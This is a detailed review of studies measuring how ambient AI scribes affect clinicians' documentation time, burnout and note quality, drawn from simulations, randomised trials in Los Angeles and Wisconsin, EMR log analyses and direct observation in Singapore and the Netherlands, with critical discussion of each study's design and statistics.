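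An experiment in London measured whole consultations. Balloch, Sridharan and colleagues (2024), in *Use of an ambient artificial intelligence tool to improve quality*, had eight clinicians from Great Ormond Street Hospital see professional actors playing children and parents. Each clinician was to see three families using the EMR alone and then three with a scribe, and had 20 minutes per family to finish a note and a letter. The team wrote 48 patient stories, matched between the conditions for age and complexity. The 47 consultations took place in an open room, several at a time, and some speakers had non-native or regional accents.

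In the London test, consultations with the scribe were 193 seconds (26.3%) shorter, which implies a drop from about 12 minutes to 9. Time spent talking to the family fell by only 28 seconds, which was not statistically significant. The saving in visit length was much larger than in Toronto. One likely reason is that the London scribe drafted two documents per visit instead of one. The measured saving may be too low, because clinicians without the scribe ran out of time on six letters.

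The result for consultation length calls for caution. The scribe always came second, so the clinicians had three consultations' practice before they used it. The timings cover only seven of the eight clinicians, and the published P value of .03 is hard to reproduce. A two-sided paired test on seven clinicians gives exactly the published P value for talking time, .32, but gives about .07 for consultation length, which is above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

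The article also declared no conflicts of interest when it appeared. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a report on later work with the same scribe, lists two of its authors as staff of Tortus, the scribe's maker: Dominic Pimenta, co-founder and chief executive, and Jasmine Balloch, chief of staff. The team published a correction to the article, *Corrigendum to ‘Use of an ambient artificial intelligence tool’* (2025).

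The most recent of these experiments is also the smallest. Gładysz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, compared four ways of writing a note at the Cantonal Hospital Aarau. Two surgeons, one a native speaker of Swiss German and the other not a native German speaker, each saw six simulated patients with hand problems such as carpal tunnel syndrome. Each of the 12 patients ended up with four notes:

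- one that the surgeon dictated for a secretary to type
- one that the surgeon dictated into speech recognition software and corrected on screen
- one that a language model wrote from the surgeon's dictation
- one that a language model wrote from a recording of the whole appointment, as a scribe does

An observer with a stopwatch timed the surgeons' own work. For the native speaker, the median time was 160 seconds with the secretary, 294 with speech recognition, 148 with dictation and a language model, and 99 with the scribe. For the other surgeon, the medians were 310, 586, 287 and 84 seconds, in the same order.

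In these results, the percentage of time saved depends heavily on what the scribe replaces. The native speaker's median time with the scribe was 66% lower than with speech recognition, but only 38% lower than when dictating to a secretary. For his or her colleague, the figures were 86% and 73%. Only the savings over speech recognition were statistically significant. A scribe would therefore save surgeons less time at a hospital that pays secretaries to type notes than at one that has switched to speech recognition, although the first hospital might also spend less on typing.

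Gładysz and colleagues used the same patients for all four methods, so differences between cases cannot be confused with differences between methods, as they can in the Toronto study. However, a surgeon who documents the same patient four times will know the case well by the last note, and they do not report the order in which the methods were used. They also left out the time the software took to produce its drafts. They acknowledge that the physicians knew the actors, and that the physicians and timekeeper necessarily knew which method was in use. Because each language group had only one surgeon, they cannot separate the effect of language from that of typing speed or personal style.

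| Experiment | Participants | What the scribe replaced | Result with a scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | 9 physicians | Typing the note | Documentation time 69.1% lower |
| Van Buchem and colleagues | 21 students | Writing a summary after a recording | Median writing or editing time 25% lower |
| Balloch and colleagues | 8 clinicians | Writing a note and letter in the EMR | Consultation 26.3% shorter |
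| Gładysz and colleagues | 2 surgeons | Dictation to a secretary | Median time 38% and 73% lower |
| Gładysz and colleagues | 2 surgeons | Speech recognition | Median time 66% and 86% lower |

The Kyoto trial suggests that a draft may sometimes slow physicians down. Its software worked from written records instead of a conversation, but the physicians faced the same choice between writing and checking. Referrals took 53 seconds longer with a draft (P = .08). Without a draft, they took roughly three minutes, compared with more than seven for a discharge summary. A short document leaves less writing to save, but the physician still has to check the draft against the record. The same could apply to a scribe's note on a brief follow-up visit.

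Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, combined results from studies of AI tools for clinical notes, seven simulated and 16 from real practice. To compare studies that used different measures, they divided each difference by its standard deviation. Where clinicians edited the drafts, documentation time fell by 0.72 standard deviations on average, which counts as a moderate effect. The same calculation for the Toronto documentation times gives a reduction of about 2.9 standard deviations, four times as large.

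Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. Standardized patients make visits more alike, which shrinks the standard deviation and inflates the result. Leaving silent reading out of documentation time inflates it further. The pooled figure is also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues rated the quality of the studies as generally low and results varied considerably between them. The London experiment was one of the 23 studies, so the review is not entirely independent evidence.

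### What a simulated clinic can and cannot show

In a laboratory, researchers can repeat a visit almost exactly and film every keystroke without exposing a real patient's private information or putting anyone's care at risk. They can also make comparisons that would make no sense in a clinic, such as having a surgeon write up the same wrist case four times. A simulation is a good way to test whether a scribe can take over most of the typing, and the Toronto result is convincing on that point despite the fixed order.

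The Toronto experiment cannot show what physicians do with the time they save. A simulated visit ends when the physician saves the note, with no other patients waiting and no family obligations. In a clinic, a physician might talk to the patient for longer, fit in another appointment or go home earlier. The London experiment found no significant change in talking time, whereas a later trial of the same scribe at nine NHS sites found 23.5% more direct interaction with patients, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*.

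A 90-minute session is also too short to show how habits change. A physician who has approved a thousand good drafts may read the next one less carefully than she read the first, which would save her more time but make an error more likely to stay in the chart. In the laboratory, physicians may have checked John Doe's note less closely than they would a real patient's, because a wrong dose in it would harm nobody.

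The physicians in Toronto used a scribe in every visit assigned to it. In practice, some patients refuse, some visits are too short to make it worthwhile, and some physicians forget to start the recording. A physician who saves four minutes of typing per visit with the scribe but uses it in only half of her visits saves an average of two minutes per visit overall.

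## Randomised trials in working clinics

A randomised trial at UCLA Health, an academic health system in Los Angeles, gave randomly chosen physicians an AI scribe for two months. They used it in about a third of their visits. With one product, their time in note (time spent in the note-writing part of the EMR) fell by nearly 10% compared with colleagues who had no scribe. With another product, it hardly changed.

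Clinicians who ask for a scribe may be further behind on their notes than their colleagues, or quicker with new software. Researchers who simply compared them with clinicians who didn't ask could mistake either difference for an effect of the scribe. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including unmeasured ones, if the groups are large enough.

The group without a scribe also shows how much documentation time would have changed anyway. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians who got Nabla, the more successful product, went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while physicians without a scribe went from 4:22 to 4:04. A study that compared the Nabla group only with its own past would have found a 15% saving and missed that the other physicians saved 7% without a scribe.

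Trials normally compare all clinicians given a scribe with all those not given one, including visits in which the clinician left the scribe switched off. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. The clinicians who keep using a scribe are probably the ones it suits, so comparing only them with the whole control group would bring back the selection bias that random assignment removes. The intention-to-treat result is the right figure for a health system deciding whether to buy licences, but it understates the scribe's effect when used, because it averages visits with and without the scribe.

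### The UCLA trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties, which ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. A third got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third got Nabla, and a third continued documenting as before. The team constrained the randomisation so that the three groups started with similar burnout scores, clinic days per week and time spent on notes.

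UCLA Health was choosing a scribe for all its clinicians at the time. Tundra Space's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the trial as an operational project whose results the team also planned to publish. Both products put their drafts directly into the EMR, which the scribes in the Toronto simulations could not do.

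The table gives the main results. Apart from the first row, the figures are differences from usual care, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% of 24,696 | 29.5% of 23,653 |
| Time in note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions (10–50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
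| Task load (0–400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0–4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Nabla's effect on time in note is statistically significant (P = .02) and DAX's is not (P = .66). DAX may still save time, since its interval includes a saving of up to 9.4%. The evidence that Nabla is the better product is also weak. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, compares the two directly and finds 7.8% less time in note with Nabla (interval 15.5% to 0.1%). The physicians rated the two products similarly.

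The Nabla group's time per note fell by 23 seconds more than the control group's. Over 25 visits, that comes to just under ten minutes, compared with about 95 minutes less typing at the rate found in the Toronto simulation.

The low use came mostly from physicians who had tried the scribe but still wrote most of their notes without it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that roughly 15% of physicians never used their assigned scribe. If they saw as many patients as everyone else, the remaining 85% used it in about 37% of their visits. Patients' refusals can explain only a little of the low use, because fewer than 10% of patients declined.

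The trial's safety data came from what physicians noticed. They rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale, and the averages of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla correspond to "occasionally". UCLA Health lists omissions and wrong pronouns as the most common errors. Physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits and reported one adverse event, which was mild. This is somewhat reassuring about frequent, obvious harm. It is weak evidence about subtler harm, because physicians would not report an omitted symptom they hadn't noticed, and the consequences of the omission might appear only after the two-month trial ended.

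### How much of the gap partial use explains

If clinicians use a scribe in a share *u* of their visits, and it cuts time by a share *c* in each of those, the average cut over all visits is

average cut = *u* × *c*

With *u* at 29.5% for Nabla and *c* at 69.1% from Murray and colleagues, the expected cut is 0.295 × 69.1% = 20.4%. The trial measured 9.5%, which is 59.6 percentage points below 69.1%. Partial use accounts for 48.7 of those points, or about four-fifths, and leaves 10.9 unexplained. For DAX, the expected cut is 23.1% and the measured cut is 1.7%, so partial use explains about two-thirds of the gap from 69.1% and leaves 21.4 points unexplained.

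Chance does not easily account for the rest. Even the favourable end of Nabla's confidence interval, a cut of 17.2%, falls short of 20.4%.

A better explanation is that the two studies timed different things. Time in note includes the time a physician spends reading and correcting a draft in the EMR, whereas the Toronto study did not count silent reading as documentation time. Time in note is closer to the Toronto measure of all work on the note, which fell by 40% in the simulations.

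| Product | Share of visits (*u*) | Expected cut if *c* = 69.1% | Expected cut if *c* = 40% | Measured cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 29.5% | 20.4% | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| DAX Copilot | 33.5% | 23.1% | 13.4% | 1.7% |

For Nabla, the predicted cut using the 40% figure is 11.8%, close to the measured 9.5% and well inside its interval. So low use and the narrower definition of documentation time are enough to explain the difference between the Toronto result and Nabla's, but not enough to explain DAX's, where the predicted cut of 13.4% lies outside the interval.

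If having a scribe changes nothing in the visits where it stays off, the cut per visit with the scribe on is the measured cut divided by the share of visits in which it was used. That gives 32% for Nabla, with a range from 6% to 58%, and 5% for DAX. As a rough comparison, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of two emergency departments in which human scribes reduced documentation time by 36%.

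The formula assumes that notes for visits with a scribe would otherwise have taken as long as the rest, but physicians might well save the scribe for their longest notes. If those notes took twice as long as the others, 29.5% of visits would account for about 46% of note-writing time. With a 69.1% cut in the time for each of those notes, the expected overall cut would rise to 31.5%, leaving a larger gap to explain. The gap would be smaller if physicians mostly used the scribe for quick visits.

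The 32% also may not hold for physicians who use Nabla all day. The physicians at UCLA chose the visits in which they used it, and presumably chose ones where they expected it to help. In other visits, it might save less time or add some.

### A staged trial in Wisconsin

Use was much higher, with a median of 71%, in a trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). The 48 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part had to be willing to use the scribe, complete the training, see at least 20 patients a week and own an Apple device. These requirements excluded some likely non-users.

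Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives a lower figure, 38% of 71,487 notes. That share covers the whole 24-week study, including notes clinicians wrote before they had the scribe.

All 66 participants eventually got the scribe, a product called Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start at different times. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), one group started in week 1, another in week 7 and the last in week 13. About a third of the clinicians therefore had a scribe for the first six weeks and about two-thirds for the next six, while the rest served as the comparison. This stepped-wedge design suits a health system that intends to give everyone the tool anyway, and it lets researchers compare each clinician's results with and without the scribe.

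In such a design, more clinicians have the scribe in the later weeks, so if clinics are quieter then, the scribe can appear to save time. Afshar and Baumann's statistical model therefore adjusted separately for each period. It also accounted for repeated measurements from the same clinician, which the Toronto analysis did not.

The scribe reduced time in notes by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, per eight-hour workday, with a confidence interval from 10 to 33 minutes. The team scaled the figures to eight hours to make part-time and full-time days comparable. Nabla's saving of 23 seconds per note would come to about ten minutes over 25 visits, less than half as much. Clinicians using Nabla also used their scribe less than half as often, which would roughly explain the gap. But the products, specialties and appointment loads differed too, so the match may be partly luck.

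After-hours work fell by 0.50 hours a day, but when the team left out the highest 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. Scaling to an eight-hour day can produce very high values. A clinician who sees patients for one hour and catches up on charts for another hour at night would be counted as doing eight hours of after-hours work. For time in notes, leaving out the top 0.5% of observations barely changed the estimate, from 0.36 to 0.34 hours.

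In *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, UW Health announced a saving of 30 minutes of documentation a day. That figure matches the after-hours result, which depends on a few extreme days. The better-supported figure for time in notes is about 22 minutes.

Usual care in the Wisconsin trial already included ways to reduce typing. Before the trial, 85% of the clinicians used templates, 59% used the dictation program Fluency Direct, and 18% had a human scribe for at least some notes. They probably had less typing for an AI scribe to replace than the Toronto physicians did.

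#### Exhaustion and fulfilment

The trial's main outcomes were about well-being rather than time. The clinicians repeatedly answered survey questions on exhaustion, detachment from other people and professional fulfilment. The team combined the first two into a burnout score, which fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (interval 0.25 to 0.62). The average at the start was 2.49, so the drop was about 18%, which Rethinking Clinical Trials rounds up to a "20% reduction in burnout". That percentage refers to the score, not the number of burned-out clinicians. The share of clinicians above the team's cut-off for high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

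Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, calls a 0.14-point rise in fulfilment non-significant, although its P value was .04. The trial had two main outcomes, and testing both raises the chance of a false positive, so the team split the usual .05 threshold equally between them. Each result therefore needed a P value below .025 to count as significant.

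#### The notes

The team also scored a random sample of 7,966 of the scribe's notes against the transcripts. On a five-point scale, the notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 4.83 for usefulness. They scored lowest, at 3.97, for combining information into a coherent summary, where a physician's judgement matters most. The trial's monitoring plan assigns this scoring to a language model, which can read thousands more notes than a panel of physicians would have time for but may miss the same things as the one that wrote them.

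Consultant360 summarises the result as less documentation time "without loss of note quality". But the scores cover only the scribe's notes, and showing that no quality was lost would also require scores for notes the clinicians wrote themselves.

The team did make that comparison for billing codes. Professional coders checked 6,110 notes, half of them from the scribe, to see whether the documentation supported the diagnosis codes on the final bill. On a ten-point scale, the scribe's notes averaged 6.87 and the clinicians' own notes 5.94. Visits were not randomly assigned to the scribe, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of visits for which clinicians turned it on.

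Afshar and Baumann raise another difficulty, which applies to every trial of this kind. The vendor can change the software without notice, so the scribe in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. The team monitored use and documentation measures over rolling two-week periods and found no drift in performance.

### Less exhaustion without less time

At UCLA, burnout measures improved as much with DAX as with Nabla, with DAX slightly ahead on all three scales, although only Nabla measurably reduced time in note. Time savings therefore seem a poor explanation for the better scores. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, the organisation's chief health information officer, Rebecca Mishuris, came to a similar view after a larger non-randomised study.

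Perhaps scribes make the work less tiring without making it shorter. Checking a draft may take less effort than composing a note from memory while trying to listen, even if it takes just as long. The fall in task load, which measures how demanding the work feels, fits this explanation. Several of the ten Wisconsin clinicians the team interviewed after the trial also said they felt less stressed and paid more attention to the patient.

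But the participants knew which group they were in, because a trial can't hide from a physician whether software is writing her notes. Physicians who hoped for a scribe may report less burnout on a survey if they got one, and more if they have to wait. Either reaction would widen the difference between the groups even if the scribe itself had no effect.

A trial of a different tool suggests this could be a large part of the effect. In August 2026, a team that included Lukac and the UCLA trial's senior author, John Mafi, posted results for software that summarises a patient's chart. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes the trial, in which 284 clinicians either had the summaries for 90 days or worked as usual. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of its summaries, and more than half of users raised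 concerns about inaccuracy or other limitations.

Clinicians given the summaries mostly ignored them, but their exhaustion scores still fell by 0.24 points, compared with 0.32 and 0.23 for the two scribes at UCLA. Task load fell by 27 points, compared with 40 and 32. Summaries that were so little used seem unlikely to relieve exhaustion as much as a scribe. Some of the relief may be real, since a good summary before a difficult appointment could help more than the few seconds involved would suggest. Still, the similar results are a reason to doubt that the scribes caused all the improvement in their trials. Giving the control group other software they would welcome would help to show how much the scribes themselves contributed.

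The Wisconsin results offer some evidence that the improvement was more than excitement about a new tool. That excitement should fade as the tool becomes ordinary, but the team found no sign of the improvement fading during the 24 weeks. Relief at having the scribe could last longer than excitement, though, particularly for clinicians who feared losing it. Nearly all of the ten interviewees said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if UW Health took it away.

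*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, identifies two randomised trials, one of them from UCLA, as the strongest evidence on scribes. The reviewers also pooled the wider literature, and the range of effects on burnout they would expect in a new setting included no improvement. For documentation time, their pooled estimate was a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. The two trials give a clinic buying a scribe reason to expect some benefit, but the pooled figures do not guarantee it.

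### A pilot trial and an alternating study

Lukac described the UCLA study as the first randomised trial to evaluate rigorously whether scribes deliver on their promise. A smaller randomised trial, *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), had appeared online eight months earlier. In it, 25 volunteer clinicians in community-based primary care used DAX for three months while another 20 documented as before.

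Use of DAX varied so much that the researchers divided the DAX group into three after the fact. Twelve clinicians used it in fewer than 45% of their visits, six in 45% to 69.9%, and seven in 70% or more. The seven heaviest users spent 1.4 minutes less on each note in visits about a specific problem, and their notes became 35% shorter. Both differences have a P value of .38, so chance could easily have produced them.

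Even a significant result for those seven would have been hard to interpret. The 25 clinicians in the DAX group were assigned at random, but the seven became heavy users by choice, perhaps because the software suited their patients or their way of talking. The DAX group also got a standardised note template, which can shorten a note by itself. The pilot is more useful as evidence of how often clinicians use a scribe. Although all had volunteered, nearly half of the DAX group left it off in most of their visits.

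Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe called Relisten at nine primary care organisations in Catalonia. Their study, *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, assigned individual consultations rather than clinicians, alternating consenting patients between a group with the scribe and a group without it.

Alternation lets physicians predict which consultations will have the scribe. A physician can then, without meaning to, put off inviting a patient with a complicated history until a consultation without it. Random assignment prevents this only if nobody can foresee the next draw. Of the patients who returned a satisfaction survey, 161 were in the scribe group and 128 were not. Strict alternation would produce nearly equal groups, so either patients without the scribe returned fewer surveys or the alternation was not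 strict.

The comparison of documentation time failed because more than 80% of the audio recordings of ordinary consultations were unusable, mostly due to being incomplete. A researcher had listened to the recordings for the sound of the keyboard to time the typing. In the usable recordings, typing took between 24% and 46% of the consultation.

Physicians using the scribe spent an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length reviewing the draft. Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues compared this with an assumed 30% to 35% for ordinary documentation, based on earlier literature and their few usable recordings, and estimated a saving of 49% to 57%. They call the calculation hypothetical, but in one sentence of the results they write that Relisten saved more than half of the time for writing notes. With the 24% to 46% range from the usable recordings instead, the saving could be anything from 37%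 to 67%. The assumed figure also includes work that a scribe does not take over, such as ordering tests and reading old results. Some of the authors work for Relisten's developer, and the analysis was not fully independent of the company.

Physicians and nurses in the study accepted 26% of the drafts without changing a character, which could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them closely. Of the errors they mentioned, 38.7% were mistakes about context or meaning, the most common kind. Another 15.6% were omissions, and 7.5% were hallucinations, which describe things nobody said or did in the visit.

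Patients in both groups were about equally satisfied, averaging between 4.35 and 4.70 out of 5 on every question. Scores that high leave little room for improvement, and a study of this size would probably have missed a difference smaller than a third of a point. *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*, an ISRCTN registry entry, describes a follow-up analysis that may provide a larger test. The analysis uses a completed trial with the same design as UCLA's, combines the two scribe groups, and compares patients' ratings of how well their physicians communicated with the ratings under usual care.

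## Computer logs and direct observation of scribes in use

The UCLA, Wisconsin and STREAMLINE trials covered 349 clinicians in total. A study based on EMR logs can cover thousands, because the system routinely records everyone's activity. An observer in the consulting room can follow only one clinician at a time, but sees work that the logs don't record.

### What the logs record

An EMR logs the time when a clinician opens a chart, clicks into a note or signs it. Software adds up the time between these events for each part of the record the clinician was using, to produce measures such as time in note. Epic, a large American EMR company, gives its customers monthly figures for each clinician through a database called Signal.

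Computer logs can overstate or understate documentation time. As *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* points out, a system that counts the time a note window is open will count too much if the clinician leaves it open while doing something else. A system that stops the clock after a few seconds without a click or keystroke avoids this problem, but it also stops the clock during silent reading. This matters particularly for scribes because the Toronto physicians spent a much larger share of the time after the conversation not typing when they used a scribe.

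EMR logs do not record work done outside the EMR. The Toronto scribes ran in a browser, so a physician could correct the draft there and paste in the finished note, leaving only a few seconds of activity in the log. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) instead used editing data from the scribe application, covering 1,295 clinicians in a European health system. Some of its authors work for the scribe's vendor. Such data include the editing that EMR logs miss, but they cannot show how long the same clinicians took before they had the scribe.

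### Comparing changes

Most log studies of scribes have no control group, according to *For the record* (2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare. The better ones compare the change among clinicians who got a scribe with the change among colleagues who did not, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

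A University of Chicago study, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (2025), shows why both subtractions are necessary. Median time in notes per appointment fell from 7.5 minutes to 7.0 for clinicians in the scribe pilot and from 9.2 to 9.0 for the control clinicians. The pilot group ended up two minutes faster than the control group, but it was already 1.7 minutes faster before it had the scribe. The pilot group's own time fell by 30 seconds, and subtracting the control group's 12-second improvement leaves a saving of about 18 seconds. This figure is rough because medians do not subtract as neatly as averages.

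The method assumes that without the scribe, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups had parallel trends before anyone adopted the scribe.

### Five American health systems

The largest of these comparisons, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA* in April 2026. It followed 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe and 6,772 who did not, at five academic institutions between June 2023 and August 2025. All five institutions used Epic and at least one of three scribes: Abridge, Ambience and DAX Copilot. Clinicians counted as adopters from the date they got access, even if they never switched the scribe on, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

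The table gives the estimated effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The time columns are in minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments.

| Group | Adopters | Documentation time | Total EMR time | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 1,809 | −16.0 (−18.3 to −13.7) | −13.4 (−17.7 to −9.1) | +0.49 (+0.17 to +0.81) |
| Primary care | 509 | −26.9 (−31.7 to −22.1) | −25.0 (−33.1 to −16.9) | +0.18 (−0.47 to +0.83) |
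| Medical specialties | 1,080 | −12.5 (−15.1 to −9.9) | −9.9 (−14.9 to −4.8) | +0.67 (+0.29 to +1.05) |
| Surgical specialties | 220 | −7.0 (−12.8 to −1.2) | −2.8 (−15.1 to +9.5) | +0.37 (−0.28 to +1.01) |
| Scribe used in at least half of visits | 577 | −27.3 (−31.6 to −23.1) | −21.3 (−28.7 to −13.9) | +1.02 (+0.48 to +1.57) |
| Scribe used less, or use unknown | 1,232 | −9.8 (−12.3 to −7.4) | −9.1 (−14.0 to −4.2) | +0.20 (−0.17 to +0.57) |

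Before they had a scribe, adopters spent 2.68 hours on documentation and 7.36 hours in the EMR for every eight hours of appointments. The savings therefore come to about 10% of documentation time and 3% of EMR time. NEJM Clinician puts the EMR savings at about two minutes per hour of clinical care, compared with the roughly one hour that primary care clinicians were spending in the EMR for each hour of care.

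The unit of the time saving is easy to misread. Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, gives the saving as 16 minutes per visit, but at that rate ten visits would eliminate almost all of the 2.68 hours of documentation.

Primary care clinicians, the closest match to the Toronto physicians, saved the most time. They also spent the most time on documentation, at 3.02 hours per eight hours of appointments, compared with 2.08 for surgical specialists. The saving was about 15% of documentation time in primary care, 8% in medical specialties and 6% in surgery.

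Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 27.6 minutes, about twice as much as senior physicians, who saved 13.3. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports a similar pattern in a Philadelphia study, where these clinicians got back 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. The 39% in the headline and the "up to 16.6%" reduction in after-hours work are the largest effects, not averages.

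In the *JAMA* study, resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, saved 94 minutes per eight hours of appointments. This figure comes from only 37 adopters, who saw about nine patients a week, so eight hours of appointments may take them a couple of weeks. Residents also started with over six hours of documentation per eight hours of appointments, which left far more room for a reduction.

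Rotenstein and colleagues point out that only about 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits. That percentage includes 452 adopters whose use was unknown, counted as if they used it less often. Among those with known use, the share was 43%.

### Clinicians who choose a scribe

At four of the five institutions, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe. Before adoption, those who did averaged 28.2 visits a week, compared with 26.3 for the others, and spent slightly longer on documentation. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of such gaps as long as they stay constant over time.

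Timing is a harder problem, because a clinician who signs up during an unusually bad month will probably have a better one next, with or without a scribe. Before the Chicago pilot, its clinicians took a median of 24.4 hours to finish and close the record of an appointment, compared with 16.9 hours for the control group. Afterwards they took 17.3 hours and the control group took 17.7. The scribe may have helped them catch up, but a group that starts unusually far behind also tends to move back towards the average.

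Rotenstein and colleagues ran two checks on this. In most months before adoption, the difference between the groups was compatible with zero, so there was no obvious sign that adopters were already improving. The team also repeated the analysis without the clinicians who never got a scribe, comparing adopters only with colleagues who would adopt one later, and found similar results. Everyone in that comparison ended up with a scribe, so general enthusiasm for new software could not explain the difference.

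Three-quarters of the non-adopters came from one institution, Mass General Brigham, but excluding it did not change the main findings either. The saving is also close to those found in the randomised trials, about 10% with Nabla and 22 minutes per eight-hour workday in Wisconsin. Self-selection therefore seems unlikely to have produced most of the saving.

The results for frequent users are less reliable because these clinicians, like the heaviest users in the STREAMLINE pilot, chose to use the scribe often. Their 27-minute saving is a reasonable guide to what enthusiastic users can expect, but a hospital that made reluctant clinicians use the scribe in every visit might save much less time.

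Before-and-after studies without a control group are open to all of these problems. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) reports that one such study, a multisite study of hospital clinicians dated 16 September 2026, found that a scribe reduced documentation burden. The study is useful mainly because it extends the evidence from clinics to hospitals.

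### Watching real consultations

The closest real-world counterpart to the Toronto experiment took place at Singapore General Hospital between December 2024 and May 2025. It also had nine clinicians, but they saw their own patients, in 78 consultations with a scribe and 91 without. One of five trained observers sat in the room and recorded what the clinician did. Each clinician always had the same observer, so an observer who was quick or slow with the timer affected consultations with and without a scribe alike.

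The team defined documentation time as all the time the clinician spent interacting with the computer before, during and immediately after the consultation. This included waiting for the draft, reading it, editing it and transferring it by hand to the EMR. It presumably also included looking up results and ordering tests, which a scribe does not do.

| Measure | Without a scribe | With a scribe | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
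|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation time | 5.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.05) |
| Share of consultation with eye contact | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.4 points (+1.9 to +13.0) |
| Consultation length | 11.5 minutes | 10.9 minutes | −0.7 (−2.6 to +1.1) |
| Total time per patient, including preparation and notes | 13.7 minutes | 13.2 minutes | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |

Documentation time fell by 15%, a change that was barely statistically significant. The change varied widely between clinicians, and two of the nine saved no documentation time. These clinicians had each used the scribe for at least 30 notes in the previous three months, so unfamiliarity with the software is unlikely to be the reason.

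Without a scribe, documentation took up about 39% of the total time per patient in Singapore, close to the 36.3% in Toronto. With a scribe, it took up 34% in Singapore and 11.2% in Toronto. Much of this gap comes from how the two studies define documentation time. The Toronto figure that includes everything after the conversation fell by 40%, which is the fairer comparison with Singapore's 15% drop.

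The rest of the gap probably comes from working with real patients and real charts. If two of the 5.3 minutes went on test results, old letters and orders, the saving of 0.8 minutes would be 24% of the time spent on the note itself. The Singapore clinicians had also practised for an average of 21 years, and some may already have had efficient templates and shortcuts, which the Toronto physicians had to do without.

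Treating every patient as new may have increased the time saved in Toronto, but the Singapore team found a similar effect for new and follow-up patients. Their scribe group included only 26 new patients, though, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

The clinicians chose which of two clinic sessions to run with the scribe, and could have picked the easier one. The mix of new and returning patients was nearly the same in both, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't measure how complicated the patients were. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* also acknowledges that the hospital developed the scribe and that the observers knew when it was on.

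A Dutch study included family doctors, who were missing from the Singapore research. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 12 general practitioners, some of them trainees, in 535 consultations. None had used a scribe before. An observer timed each doctor for two days' worth of consultations. The doctors then had two weeks to learn a scribe called Juvoly QuickConsult before the observer returned on the same weekdays.

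Documentation time, including waiting, pasting and reviewing, fell by 42.7 seconds per consultation (interval 30.8 to 56.3), very close to the 48 seconds in Singapore. Over 25 visits, these reductions would save 18 and 20 minutes, in line with the *JAMA* study and far less than the 95 minutes that the Toronto typing figure would imply. An earlier study with continuous observation, which van Linschoten and colleagues cite, found no significant change in documentation time.

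The Dutch scribe connected directly to the EMR for only two of the 12 doctors, and they saved about as much time as the rest. This suggests that copying and pasting takes little time, though two doctors are too few to be sure.

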